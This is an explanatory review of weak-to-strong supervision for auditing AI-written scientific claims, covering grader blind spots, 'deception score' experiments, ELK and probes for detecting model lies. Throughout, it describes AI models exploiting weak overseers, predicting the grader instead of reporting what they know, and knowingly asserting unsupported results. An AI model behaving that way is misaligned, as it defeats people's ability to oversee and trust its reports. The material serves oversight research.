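One test of the idea used film reviews. The grader was a rule that labeled a review positive if "incredible" occurred more often than "horrible", and negative if it occurred less often. The student was a linear classifier on top of a language model's sentence embeddings. The table shows the worst of five training runs.

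| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Connection between similar reviews (c) | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Grader's error | 11% | 33% |
| Upper bound on the student's error, from a tighter formula | 5% | 37% |
| Student's error | 4% | 35% |

The student corrected most of the rule's mistakes where the connection was strong, but made no net improvement where it was weak. It also did much better than chance on reviews that the rule had left unlabelled, with error rates of 16% and 29%. This suggests that a student can still judge "not verified" claims when they are left out of its training data.

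The student's features also matter. A student that only counts words could reproduce the rule exactly by putting all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible".

Claim C doesn't satisfy the conditions. If auditors reword it or substitute another drug, the grader will still accept it. The grader's error rate on faulty subgroup comparisons is close to 100%, so the theorem guarantees nothing for them. A student that treats similar claims alike would only accept them more consistently. A neighbour could help only if it had the same flaw in a form that the grader recognises, such as a report stating that the difference between women and men was never tested.

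### Hidden flaws that come with visible ones

The grader can also label a claim correctly for a reason unrelated to the flaw it cannot represent. Suppose authors who compare p-values wrongly also tend to misquote numbers. The grader flags their claims because of the misquoted numbers, so the student sees many faulty comparisons labelled "unsupported" and could learn to recognise those as well.

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) proves that a small neural network can learn signals that its weak grader cannot represent. Each example in the data contains easy signals, hard signals or both, along with random noise. The hard signals can appear with either sign. The grader is a linear model, so anything it learns from a hard signal has the opposite effect when the sign flips. On examples with only hard signals, it is right half the time. The student has an extra layer that lets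 it treat the two signs separately. It learns the hard signals from examples that contain both easy and hard signals, because the grader has labelled those correctly.

In one simulation, 40% of the examples had only easy signals, 30% only hard ones and 30% both. The grader was right 85.1% of the time, about what it would score by guessing on the hard-only examples and getting everything else right. The student's results depended on how many weak labels it received:

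- With 75 labels, it memorised them and did about as well as the grader.
- With 2,000, it also memorised them but outperformed the grader.
- With 20,000, it became almost perfect early in training, then got worse as training continued.

The researchers attribute the decline to wrong labels on about half of the hard-only examples. Once the student fits the correct labels well, most of the remaining training signal comes from the wrong ones, so it learns to ignore the hard signals.

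The three-feature example behaves in a similar way. If u and v have a correlation of 0.5 and the student is trained in small steps from weights of zero, the weight on v, which represents the reasoning, first rises to about 0.19 because v is now correlated with the labels. It then falls back to zero because u alone accounts for the labels better.

Results on real images were much less striking. Oh and colleagues used pairs of handwritten digits and dimmed some digits to 2% of their brightness to make them hard to read. The grader was right about 86% of the time. The student scored 84.6% with 500 weak labels, 88.5% with 1,500 and 86.6% with 2,500. The student's accuracy varied by a few points between runs, so the differences could be partly due to chance.

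The proof requires examples with both flaws to be considerably more common than hard-only ones, which is the important condition for an audit. Claim C is a hard-only example because every number in it is correct. If most faulty comparisons come from otherwise careful authors, the student will have few examples with both flaws to learn from. It might also learn to flag every comparison between women and men, including the sound ones.

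### A student that already has the right concept

Burns and colleagues explained their results by proposing that a strong model can already do the task, so the labels only need to indicate which task is wanted. The three-feature example can show what this would achieve.

Suppose pre-training has given the student a single concept of support, u + 0.6v, and fine-tuning can only scale it up or down. The best fit to the grader's labels is a scale of 1/1.36, or about 0.74. The student's score becomes 0.74u + 0.44v, and its error is about 0.10 instead of 0.36. A sound claim whose numbers match now scores 1.18, and claim C scores 0.29. The student puts all the claims in the right order, although v did not affect any label.

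This works only because the student's prior concept was right. If the truth were u − 0.6v, the same student would have an error of 1.15, which is worse than the grader's. The labels would look the same in both cases, so we can't tell from them whether the prior concept can be trusted.

Training can also destroy the knowledge. Suppose u and v have separate weights, and the student starts with a weight of 0.6 on v and none on u. The labels teach it that u matters and v doesn't. If both weights change at the same rate, the error falls from 1.00 to a minimum of 0.26, when about a quarter of the adjustment remains, and then rises to 0.36. Stopping at the minimum would preserve some of the knowledge about v.

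Pre-training data includes both correct and faulty comparisons of p-values, so it is unclear whether a strong language model's concept of a supported claim requires a valid comparison. This may depend on how the auditors phrase the question.

### What the two models' representations determine

*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) combines both models in one formula. Each model turns a claim into a long list of numbers, called a representation. Some patterns in those numbers are strong enough to look the same in new data as in the training sample, and the paper calls these the principal part. Only what a model learns through the principal part affects its answers to new questions.

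Let y be the list of correct answers for n training examples. P_w and P_s stand for keeping only what the grader and the student can learn from their principal parts. The average squared difference between the student trained on weak labels and the same model trained on clean labels is then approximately

‖P_s(I − P_w)y‖² / n,

where ‖·‖² is here the sum of squares. Read from right to left, the formula starts with the correct answers, removes what the grader can learn, and keeps what the student could have learned from the rest. In the three-feature example, the correct answers are u + 0.6v. Removing u leaves 0.6v, which the student can represent, so the difference is 0.36.

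A student with richer features can therefore fall further short of the performance it would reach with clean labels. For a student that can't represent v, this shortfall is zero, because clean labels wouldn't have taught it about v either.

Xue and colleagues also work through a case in which the student memorises all of the grader's labels, including the wrong ones, and still outperforms the grader on new data. The grader receives the true answer mixed with noise and has an error of 0.40, but the student inherits only 0.16 of this. The student stores the grader's noise in features that are specific to the training examples and hardly affect its answers to new ones. An auditor who finds that a student matches all its training labels therefore can't conclude that it will copy the grader on new claims.

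The inherited error of 0.16 is also fairly harmless. The student's answers are 60% of their correct values but in the right order, so a suitable threshold would still separate good claims from bad ones. The inherited error of 0.36 in the three-feature example, however, hides an entire type of flaw. An auditor can't tell from the size of the remaining error which of these has happened.

The formula contains the correct answers, but P_s(I − P_w) can be computed without them. Xue and colleagues measured how large it could be for any task and compared this with the error of students trained on weak labels. Their setups included 150 small models that predicted molecular properties, 22 embedding models that judged everyday ethics, and 28 language models that labelled data for the larger Qwen-7B. In each case, the measure correlated strongly with the student's error. Among the smaller language models,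 it predicted the results much better than model size did.

Auditors could use this measure to compare candidate graders before paying any experts. But it describes the worst case over all tasks, and doesn't identify which concepts a grader lacks or show whether detecting unsupported claims requires them.

### How much of this applies to language models?

A real strong student is more complex than a weighted sum of three features, but Xue and colleagues give some reasons why the linear results may still be useful. Developers often train only a linear layer on top of a fixed model. Earlier research found that fine-tuning changes a language model so little that a linear approximation describes much of the change. When they adjusted all of Qwen-7B in a test, the predicted trend still appeared on science questions, product reviews and reading comprehension. They describe this test as a proof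 of concept because they had to choose how to define the representations and tune several settings.

The guarantees become weaker for the kind of training that language models usually receive. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied classification with a loss based on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. If D is the average divergence between the grader's and the student's answers, then

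|student's error − grader's error| ≤ C√D,

where C is a constant. A student that closely matches its grader can't be much better, but it can't be much worse either. Unlike the misfit theorem, this result doesn't say which of the two is better. The researchers recover a guaranteed improvement only for a different type of task and with an extra assumption about the models' confidence.

A similar bound holds for calibration, which is how well a model's stated probabilities match how often it is right. On a scale from 0 to 2, the calibration errors of student and grader differ by at most 2√(1 − e^(−D)), which is 0.20 for D = 0.01. A student that closely imitates a badly calibrated grader will therefore be badly calibrated too, and auditors shouldn't take its probabilities at face value when they decide which claims to check.

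Li and Cai's formulas assume a linear student. They also stop applying if the auditors choose new training settings for each set of labels. All of Li and Cai's experiments used synthetic data.

The argument about u + 0.6v and u − 0.6v, however, doesn't depend on the student being linear. Both worlds produce the same claims and the same weak labels, so a student of any size receives the same training data in both and ends up with the same judgements. If it judges claim C correctly, the knowledge came from somewhere other than the labels, most likely its pre-training. The linear theory can't predict how often this happens in real language models, but experiments that deliberately give the grader a blind spot can measure it.

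## Have experiments found failures where the weak grader is blind?

Experiments have found failures of roughly this kind, though none involved scientific claims. Two groups sorted errors afterwards by how confident the grader had been. Others made one type of example rare, or added a distracting feature to the questions. None of these studies deliberately removed a concept from the grader to see what the student would learn without it.

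### Adding a goal that conflicts with the grader's labels

*Super(ficial)-Alignment* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) studied students that had to satisfy both a weak grader and a conflicting goal. Such students will lose some accuracy on the grader's task, and the paper examined whether they lose it mainly on cases the grader can't judge.

The task was to pick which of two replies to a prompt was harmless. The researchers split 12,000 examples into three equal parts. They trained the grader and the strong ceiling on human labels for the first part, had the grader label the second part for the student, and kept the third for testing. The models ranged from the smallest GPT-2 to OPT-6.7B, and later tests added Mistral-7B and Llama 3.

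Each student had up to three versions:

- One trained only on the grader's labels.
- One had an extra term in its loss. Whenever it leaned towards the harmful reply, this term pushed it further in that direction.
- One also trained on 4,000 examples that favoured helpful replies, a goal that sometimes conflicts with harmlessness.

Yang and colleagues count a model as knowing the answer if it gives the correct reply a probability of at least 0.75. Let p_w be the grader's probability for the correct reply and p_c the ceiling's. A lost case is one that the student gets right when it trains only on the grader's labels and wrong when it also has the second goal. The deception score is then

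DS = (lost cases with p_c ≥ 0.75 > p_w) / (all lost cases).

If the second goal causes 200 lost cases, and the ceiling answers 60 of them correctly but the grader doesn't, the score is 0.3.

When the models learned to score replies, all the deception scores were around or above 0.2. Some exceeded 0.5, especially with the smallest grader. Scores rose with the student's capability and fell with the grader's. The pattern was the same with thresholds of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.85, and when the researchers trained the models to favour the preferred replies directly. With this direct training, though, students with the two weakest graders did worse than the graders themselves. The researchers ran each experiment only once, so small differences between pairs of models may be due to chance.

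A scientific audit could easily have a second goal of raising fewer flags, because checking them takes people's time. If auditors rewarded a student for this, the flags it dropped might be mainly those on claims where the grader's labels had given it the least guidance.

### Was the student taking advantage of the grader?

A high deception score doesn't show that the student exploited the grader's ignorance. A stronger student can answer more questions that the grader can't, so more of the lost cases would fall in this group even if the second goal caused losses at random. Yang and colleagues checked this with GPT-2-XL as the grader. As the student became more capable, the deception score grew faster than this group's share of all test cases. They concluded that stronger models are more prone to deceive.

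A simpler explanation is that a student trained on the grader's labels may be close to undecided in these cases, where the labels are least reliable, so a small influence from another training goal can change its answer. The one case that the researchers describe in detail, in which a user asks how to steal electricity, fits this explanation. The grader gave the harmless reply a probability of 0.43, and the ceiling gave it 0.99. The student was barely right when trained only on the grader's labels, giving the harmless reply 0.53, and it gave that reply 0.30 when it also trained on the helpfulness examples.

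The 0.99 came from the ceiling, which was trained on human labels. It shows what the strong model could have learned from better labels, but not that the student had learned the answer and withheld it. The student may instead have been uncertain. A control experiment could help distinguish these explanations by replacing the grader's labels with ones that are wrong at random on some of the cases the ceiling gets right. If the second goal did as much damage with those labels, uncertainty would be enough to explain the result.

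Yang and colleagues also compared the ceiling with students that had no second goal. Again, the grader lacked the answer in many of the cases that only the ceiling got right, and the share of such cases rose with the gap in capability. The researchers acknowledge that wrong weak labels could explain this. This comparison is probably more relevant to an ordinary audit, because inherited errors matter whether or not anyone adds a second goal.

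### Attempts to reduce the damage

The researchers tried training the student only on cases where the grader gave the correct reply a probability of at least 0.75, which requires clean labels. This didn't solve the problem, possibly because the filter removes bad labels for difficult cases without supplying good ones, so the student remains unsure about those cases. Giving less weight to labels the grader was unsure about also had little effect.

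Yang and colleagues bootstrapped from the weak grader to Mistral-7B through one intermediate model, adding the second goal only in the last step. This consistently lowered the deception score and improved accuracy, though they describe the benefit as limited. They suggest that the intermediate model could answer some questions that the original grader could not. An intermediate model would help with claim C (the faulty comparison of p-values) only if it could assess the statistics correctly.

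They also ran a small test, with 400 test examples, in which the main goal was honesty. GPT-2 models learned to prefer replies that declined unanswerable questions, while a second set of examples rewarded helpfulness. The same pattern appeared. This test is a little closer to an audit, where a student should sometimes answer that the evidence doesn't settle the matter.

### Confident errors where the grader is unsure

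Another experiment, from 2026, used a measure that needs neither a second goal nor a ceiling model. It counts errors that the student makes confidently while the grader is unsure. If p_s is the student's probability for the correct reply,

blind-spot deception = (cases with p_s < 0.25 and p_w between 0.25 and 0.75) / (all cases the student gets wrong).

The grader was a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, and the student was one with 8 billion. The researchers trained the grader either by having it imitate replies that people preferred or by reinforcement learning from people's preferences. They trained the student in the same two ways, using the grader's preferences instead of people's. They tested all four combinations on two datasets about harmful replies, PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF, with 5,000 test examples from each.

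The table shows what share of the student's errors were confident ones. The last column adds cases where the grader was confidently wrong too.

| Dataset | Grader's training | Student's training | Grader unsure | Grader unsure or confidently wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Imitation | Imitation | 0.2% | 2.7% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Imitation | Reinforcement | 1.9% | 4.5% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Reinforcement | Imitation | 0.6% | 2.6% |
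| PKU-SafeRLHF | Reinforcement | Reinforcement | 45.7% | 48.6% |
| HH-RLHF | Imitation | Imitation | 2.3% | 13.8% |
| HH-RLHF | Imitation | Reinforcement | 16.2% | 23.8% |
| HH-RLHF | Reinforcement | Imitation | 4.0% | 13.2% |
| HH-RLHF | Reinforcement | Reinforcement | 7.3% | 30.0% |

The last column is more relevant to claim C, because a grader that lacks the relevant statistical knowledge will probably accept the claim with confidence, and blind-spot deception leaves out such cases. In the last row of the table, the grader was confidently wrong in about three quarters of the cases that the wider measure counts. An auditor who looked only for claims on which the grader was uncertain would miss them. Yang and colleagues' deception score includes these cases because it counts a grader as not knowing the answer whenever p_w is below 0.75.

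The researchers also looked for a warning sign. They had the grader relabel the data three times and measured how much the student's confidence varied. Across the eight rows, this variance had a rank correlation of 0.93 with blind-spot deception, or 0.89 without the most extreme row. This is appealing because an auditor could measure the variance without clean labels. But part of the correlation may be automatic, since a student whose confidence stays near 0.5 can have neither high variance nor confident errors. The researchers didn't test whether reducing the variance reduces the errors.

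There are reasons to give these results little weight. The published counts imply that the students chose the wrong reply in 47% to 56% of the test cases, about the rate expected from guessing. The researchers inferred each model's preference from the probability it assigned to each reply, which may not match the answer it would give if asked to judge them. The figures are also hard to reconcile, because the student with by far the most confident errors has one of the narrowest spreads of confidence across the test set.

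### What "deception" means in these experiments

In both experiments, "deception" means a pattern of errors. A student can have a high deception score without any representation of the grader, plan or tendency to mislead people. The second experiment's researchers state that their measure doesn't prove strategic intent. Yang and colleagues sometimes write as if students make these errors on purpose, but their score doesn't test that.

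Other researchers use stricter definitions. *AgentDecept* (2026) counts an AI agent as deceptive only if the record of its actions shows that it materially misled the user about the task, its actions or the outcome. Failing at the task is not enough, and the definition does not address the agent's intent. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) describes a monitor that first checks ten innocent explanations, including ordinary error, and raises no flag if the evidence can't distinguish deception from a plausible alternative. Under either approach, choosing the worse of two replies would not count as deception without further evidence.

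If the student misses claim C because the grader's labels taught it to accept such comparisons, better labels should help. Auditors would need a different response if the student can recognise the flaw but deliberately withholds its judgement, and they can't tell from either score which of the two has happened.

### When another feature stands out more than truth

A student can also learn the wrong distinction because another feature of the claims is more prominent. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two kinds of method. Unsupervised methods, such as CCS, look for a model's own answers without using labels. Easy-to-hard methods train on an easy task with clean labels and rely on the skill carrying over to a harder one. The easy task was judging statements about which of two numbers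 is larger.

These experiments didn't test weak-to-strong fine-tuning, but their results are still relevant because several ways of improving it, including the confidence loss, also reinforce the answers the student model already tends to give.

In one test, Llama 3.1 8B had to say which of two solutions to a maths problem was correct. The researchers added a sentence in which a professor gives an answer that matches one of the solutions, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation in one solution lowered most methods' accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense lowered it by less than 2. The researchers think the professor's opinion lowered accuracy more because it was more salient to the model.

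They also used political statements that fact-checkers had rated. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, nearly every method gave answers that matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. The one exception combined many directions in the model's activations, but it failed on a similar test with offensive comments. Cluster-Norm, a correction that other researchers had designed for this problem, made no appreciable difference in the test with the professor.

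In a scientific audit, the distracting feature could be a confident tone, a famous laboratory or a political slant. A student judging studies of gun control might separate the claims by which side they favour. Weak labels could prevent this by showing the student which distinction the auditors want. The labels won't help if the grader's verdicts follow the same feature, and a small grader may well rate confidently worded claims more highly.

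### When unsupported claims are rare

Canavan and colleagues also tested what happens when one class is rare. The models had to tell safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones, and 50%, 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe. With 99% or 100% safe data, only the easy-to-hard method had an AUROC above 0.75. It reached 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.67 with the 8B model. The imbalance couldn't affect this method because it had learned from the statements about numbers, not the commands.

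CCS can fail when every claim in the training data is correct. It first subtracts the average "yes" and "no" activations, and if "yes" is always the true answer, this can remove the difference between true and false answers that the probe needs. On maths problems, CCS became significantly worse when all the training solutions were correct. Surprisingly, when all of them were wrong, it did as well as with balanced data or better.

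Unsupported claims in general may not be this rare in AI-written papers, but a particular flaw, like the one in claim C, could easily be. An unsupervised method would then have very few examples from which to find the distinction.

Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied rare cases in weak-to-strong training. In their example, a model learning to tell cows from camels may rely on the background, because cows usually stand in pastures and camels in deserts. The rare cases are animals in unusual places. The share of rare cases can differ between the clean data that trains the grader and the data that the grader labels for the student.

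In the mathematical model, a student with enough weak labels always beats its grader if the two shares are equal. If they differ, the student may not beat the grader even with unlimited labels, and its gain tends to shrink as the squared difference between the shares grows. Experiments with several image datasets and ten pairs of models supported this.

This could happen unnoticed in an audit. Experts who prepare clean labels for the grader might deliberately include many claims like B, in which a precise figure comes from the wrong experiment. If such claims make up 30% of the grader's training data but 2% of the reports it labels, the student may gain less than expected. The theory concerns the student's gain over the grader, not the student's final accuracy, so the extra examples could still be worthwhile.

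As a remedy, Liu and colleagues propose retraining the student after the usual training, using only the examples where it is most confident and a loss that is less sensitive to wrong labels. This improved results consistently when the shares were far apart, without anyone having to identify the rare cases. However, their theory assumes that both models can represent the correct answer, which the grader can't do in a true blind spot. A student that confidently accepts claim C would then train on its own mistake.

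### Questions without a settled answer

The third test by Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political opinions that nobody can mark as correct or incorrect. A good method should give firm verdicts on the maths and intermediate scores to the opinions. To measure this, the researchers calculated how much of the variation in the scores came from the maths:

R = ½Var(M) / [½Var(M) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_M − μ_P)²].

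M stands for the scores on maths, P for the scores on political opinions, and μ for an average score. If the maths and opinion scores have the same average and variance, R is 0.5. If the variance of the opinion scores is a tenth of that of the maths scores, R is about 0.91.

Every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method scored below 0.6, even though some ranked the maths solutions well, with an AUROC above 0.8. Some had learned to separate maths from politics rather than correct answers from incorrect ones. According to the researchers' blog post, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), another method, which repeatedly puts the model's own answers back into its prompt as examples, ended up classifying all the politically liberal answers as correct.

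The scientific equivalent is a question that research hasn't settled, such as whether a food additive is harmful at low doses. An audit can avoid part of the problem because it checks whether the evidence supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. The problem returns when experts disagree about how much evidence is enough. A confident verdict from the student would then falsely suggest that experts agree.

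Canavan and colleagues tried combining several unsupervised predictors, and also tried adding the easy task's labels to an unsupervised method. Both sometimes helped, but neither was reliable. They warn that such failures can go unnoticed in real use, because people use these methods when they have no correct answers to check against.

### Testing a blind spot on scientific claims

An auditor can't use the percentages from these experiments to estimate how many unsupported scientific claims a student would miss, because most of the tasks were choices between two replies or solutions, and many of the graders were far weaker than today's small models.

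A direct test would give the grader a known blind spot. Researchers could remove faulty subgroup comparisons from its training data and check that it accepts them. They would then train a student on the grader's labels and measure its recall on new faulty subgroup comparisons. They would also measure recall for the strong model before fine-tuning and for the ceiling model.

Suppose the strong model catches 50% of the faulty comparisons before fine-tuning and the ceiling model catches 85%. If the student catches 20%, fine-tuning has made it worse at detecting the flaw. If it still catches 50%, its ability to detect the flaw has not changed. A second student, trained on the same labels but without any subgroup comparisons, would help explain a drop. If its recall also fell to 20%, the grader's other labels would be enough to explain the loss, and removing the mislabelled comparisons would not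 prevent it.

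## Does the audited model know that its claim is unsupported?

Weak labels mostly bring out what a strong model can already recognise, so what an audit can find depends on what the model knows about its claim. There are three possibilities:

- The model knows the claim is unsupported and asserts it anyway.
- It would notice the problem if someone asked, but it never checked.
- It shares the mistake and would defend the claim if asked.

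The report can look the same in all three cases, as the example claims show:

| | Knows and asserts anyway | Would notice if asked | Shares the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim A (missing paper) | It searched for the paper, found nothing and cited it anyway | It wrote the reference from memory, and doubts it when asked | It insists that the paper exists |
| Claim B (wrong experiment) | It saw the 84% and reported the 91% | It copied from the wrong file, and corrects the figure when asked to compare | The files have misleading names, and it takes 91% for the right result |
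| Claim C (faulty comparison) | It knows the comparison proves nothing | It explains the error when asked about the statistics | It considers the comparison valid |
| What weak labels can do | Bring out the knowledge, unless the student withholds it or learns to copy the grader | Help the most, though a direct question may work as well | Little, unless the grader knows something the student doesn't |

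It also matters where the knowledge is stored. Whatever a model knows about the statistics in claim C is in its parameters, so every copy has it. In claim B, the agent learned the 84% figure from a file it read during the job, so a copy that starts a new session won't know the figure unless the auditors supply the file or the agent's log.

### Finding out what a model believes

Researchers have proposed several working definitions of belief. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tries to detect "knowing falsehoods", statements that a model makes while believing them to be false. Under its definition, a model believes something if it says so when questioned neutrally, or if it could not have predicted its training text so well without absorbing it. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) measures belief much as Ren and colleagues do, by asking each question five times when the model has no incentive to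 lie. It then drops every question on which the model's belief is wrong, so its results don't cover shared mistakes.

Asking a capable model once may be enough to learn what it believes. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) inferred a model's belief from many of its responses, then tested how well a single question about the probability could replace them. For the best models, that one answer accounted for over 90% of the full set's predictive performance. The single question worked much less well for weak models, whose actions were also less consistent with their beliefs.

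An auditor could therefore show the audited model its own claim and evidence in several new sessions, and ask whether the evidence supports the claim. If it says yes every time, it probably shares the mistake. If it says no, either it knew the claim was unsupported when it wrote it, or it would have noticed if it had checked. Only a record of the original job can show which. For claim B, the log might show that the agent opened the right file and discussed the 84% before writing 91%. Questioning the model takes much less work than training a student, so it makes sense to try it first, but it fails if the model has a reason to hide what it knows.

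### Predicting the grader instead of judging the claim

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the problem of getting a model to report such information, which it calls ELK. Its example is an AI that guards a diamond. The AI predicts what a camera will show after each possible series of actions, then carries out the actions whose predicted video looks best to people. Some of those actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the video correctly, the AI has to represent the tampering somewhere, even though the video doesn't show it.

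The obvious solution is to train an extra part of the model, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People can supply the answers for simple scenes in which they are sure what happened. But at least two reporters would do well on those scenes:

- The direct translator looks up what the AI has worked out about the room and puts it into words.
- The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video, and gives that answer.

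Once the AI finds a way to tamper that people can't see, the translator reports the tampering, but the simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

In a scientific audit, the weak grader takes the place of the person. Suppose it labels 1,000 claims and gets 100 wrong. A student that reports what it knows, and is right about every claim, disagrees with those 100 labels, so training favours a student that predicts the grader perfectly. If the auditors find and remove the wrong labels, both students fit the other 900 equally well, so training still doesn't favour the honest one. The two students would give different answers on claim C, because the grader would wrongly accept it.

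Strong students can still outperform their graders because real training doesn't find the student that best fits the labels. A student may start close to direct translation because that is easier to learn, then drift towards predicting the grader. This would be consistent with the increase in copying that Burns and colleagues saw during training.

Christiano and colleagues considered several ways to break the tie. One is to let a person operate the vault and try to fool other people. The operator knows what happened, so the labels are right even when an observer would be wrong. The equivalent in an audit is to have the person who plants an error also label it. A student that predicts an ordinary grader would then score worse, but it could learn to predict a very thorough grader who checks for every flaw they can understand. That student would label the planted errors correctly and still accept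 flaws that the person planting errors couldn't understand. This could be good enough for claim C, since many statisticians could plant such errors, but it wouldn't help with a flaw that no expert has yet recognised.

The researchers' organisation, the Alignment Research Center, then invited solutions from others. According to its *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes, but it had a counterexample to every main family of proposals. One idea was to reward reporters whose answers differ between situations that look identical on camera, since a human simulator can't tell those situations apart. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the AI's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick any story that fits the video. Its answers vary, but they don't depend on what actually happened. A student rewarded in this way might flag, at random, some of the claims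 that look sound to the grader.

The organisation rejects a method if it can describe any plausible case in which the method fails, because it wants methods that still work on far more capable systems. A method with such a counterexample could still work well on current models.

### A proof that good labels are not enough

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalize the problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They represent the world and the model's beliefs about it as two causal diagrams. They call an answer honest if no other answer is more probable according to the model's diagram. For a sufficiently capable model with enough information, honest answers and true answers are the same, so rewarding true answers seems like a good way to train honesty.

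They prove two results about what happens when the reward comes from an evaluator that does its best but can be wrong:

- If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that follow a learnable pattern, every "robustly capable" model predicts the evaluator instead of answering honestly.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, the training may still produce a model that predicts the evaluator. This holds for any method that has no preference among robustly capable models.

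The first result applies only to a "robustly capable" model, meaning one that earns the highest possible reward under every change in its circumstances. No real student does this, so the result doesn't rule out weak-to-strong audits, even though small models make many learnable mistakes. Students that outperform their graders show that imperfect training can be an advantage. More thorough training on weak labels brings a student closer to the case the result describes, which is a good reason to stop training early.

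The second result doesn't rule out training a model to answer honestly, because a training method can favor some models over others. For example, it could examine the model's internal computations or rely on some kinds of answer being easier to learn. Friedl and colleagues assume that the model and its developers divide the world into the same variables. If a strong model represents experiments using concepts that people don't have, it may be unclear what would count as an honest answer.

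*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes training a model with evaluators of varying quality, telling it how good each one is, and then asking it in deployment for the answers an ideal evaluator would prefer. An auditor could label the same kinds of claims with graders of several sizes and tell the student each grader's quality. This might work well for errors that better graders catch more often. But if every grader accepts an unsupported claim, the labels contain no trend that would lead the student to reject it.

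### Can auditors read the answer from internal states?

If answers alone can't guarantee honesty, the model's activations may help. *Detecting Hallucinations in Scientific Claims* (Cao, Yu and Subbalakshmi, 2025) describes one of the closest tests to a scientific audit. Its system combined prompting with a classifier on a model's hidden states, and was built for a competition on AI-written answers to research questions. The data consisted of 3,592 claims, each with scientific abstracts as evidence. The organisers had added some of the errors deliberately. The system had to decide whether the abstracts supported a claim, contradicted it or left it unverifiable.

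1. Llama 3.1 70B read the claim and the abstracts, along with a few worked examples.
2. It wrote a justification and then a verdict.
3. The researchers recorded its last-layer activations at the last word fragment it produced.
4. A logistic regression, trained on 80% of the claims, turned these activations into a new verdict. The language model itself did not change.

The competition data came in an easier and a harder batch. A claim went into the easier batch if an expert and a language model had given it the same label. If they disagreed, a second expert decided the label, and the claim went into the harder batch or the final test. The table shows micro-F1 in percent, which is the same as accuracy for a task like this.

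| Method with Llama 3.1 70B | Easier batch | Harder batch |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting, with a justification before the verdict | 75 | 54 |
| Classifier on hidden states | 87 | 62 |

The comparison is rough because the classifier's results come from the remaining 20% of the claims. On the competition's own test, the classifier raised the weighted F1 from 0.49 to 0.59, so the gain seems real. The difference between the batches matters more for an audit, because a weak grader is likely to get wrong the claims on which a language model disagrees with an expert, and the hidden states were much less informative on those claims. A newer model, Llama 3.3 70B, scored 65% on the harder batch with prompting alone. Some of the difficulty may also come from the labels, since Cao and colleagues disagreed with several of them.

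Llama had not written any of these claims, so the experiment shows what a reader can recognise. It can't show whether the author knew.

### Models that are known to know

Testing whether a probe can recover knowledge that a model contradicts requires a model that certainly has that knowledge. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, made 96 such models by fine-tuning each of eight open models on each of twelve datasets. The models answered correctly when the prompt named Alice and made systematic errors when it named Bob. For addition problems, for example, they accepted a sum when the prompt named Bob only if its first digit was one too high.

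The researchers trained linear probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. A probe could learn to detect either the right answer or the answer the model was about to give, because the two are the same for Alice. In the middle layers, the probes mostly tracked the right answer even for Bob. The best method recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between untruthful and truthful contexts. It still recovered 75% when the probe was trained only on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest.

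The same method recovered only 40% on SciQ science questions in that harder test. This is a reason for caution in audits, although SciQ covers school science and doesn't involve checking evidence.

The researchers also built an anomaly detector that needed no examples of untruthful behaviour. It learned what the probes' outputs across all layers normally looked like on Alice's easy questions, and flagged anything unusual. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. An auditor could use such a detector to choose claims for closer inspection. However, fine-tuning had given these models two clearly separate modes, and a model that occasionally overstates a result may not have such a distinct mode to detect.

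### Probes on new kinds of claims

Probes often perform very well on material like their training data. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) reached an AUROC of 0.952 with plain logistic regression, which matched or beat twelve more complex designs. Almost all of the signal was a shift along one direction in the activations. But their examples came in controlled pairs, and results on new material vary widely.

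At one extreme, *Rift* (2026) reports perfect transfer between subjects. Each probe on a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to detect lies about one subject (geography, science or history) and had an AUROC of 1.00 on the other two. All the questions had the same format, and the researchers left testing other formats to future work.

At the other extreme, *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) examined small sets of neurons whose activity predicts hallucinations. Across six domains, the average AUROC was 0.783 in the domain that supplied the training data. In other domains it was 0.563, not much better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

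These two results may differ because of what the model knew. A model that lies about a capital city has the right answer available, while one that hallucinates may have no better answer, and its uncertainty could look different in law than in medicine. This is only a possible explanation, because the methods also differ in other ways. If it is right, probes should work best when a model knowingly makes an unsupported claim and worst when the model is itself mistaken.

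However, even deliberate falsehoods differ from each other. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B with five types of statement: true by definition, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. The probes had an AUROC above 0.95 on the type they were trained on and also worked well on the other four. To test the probes on sycophantic lies, the researchers asked the model a science or mathematics question, recorded its answer, and asked again with a note from a supposed expert who preferred a different answer. When the model switched to the expert's answer, the probes detected the lie barely better than chance (AUROC of about 0.55).

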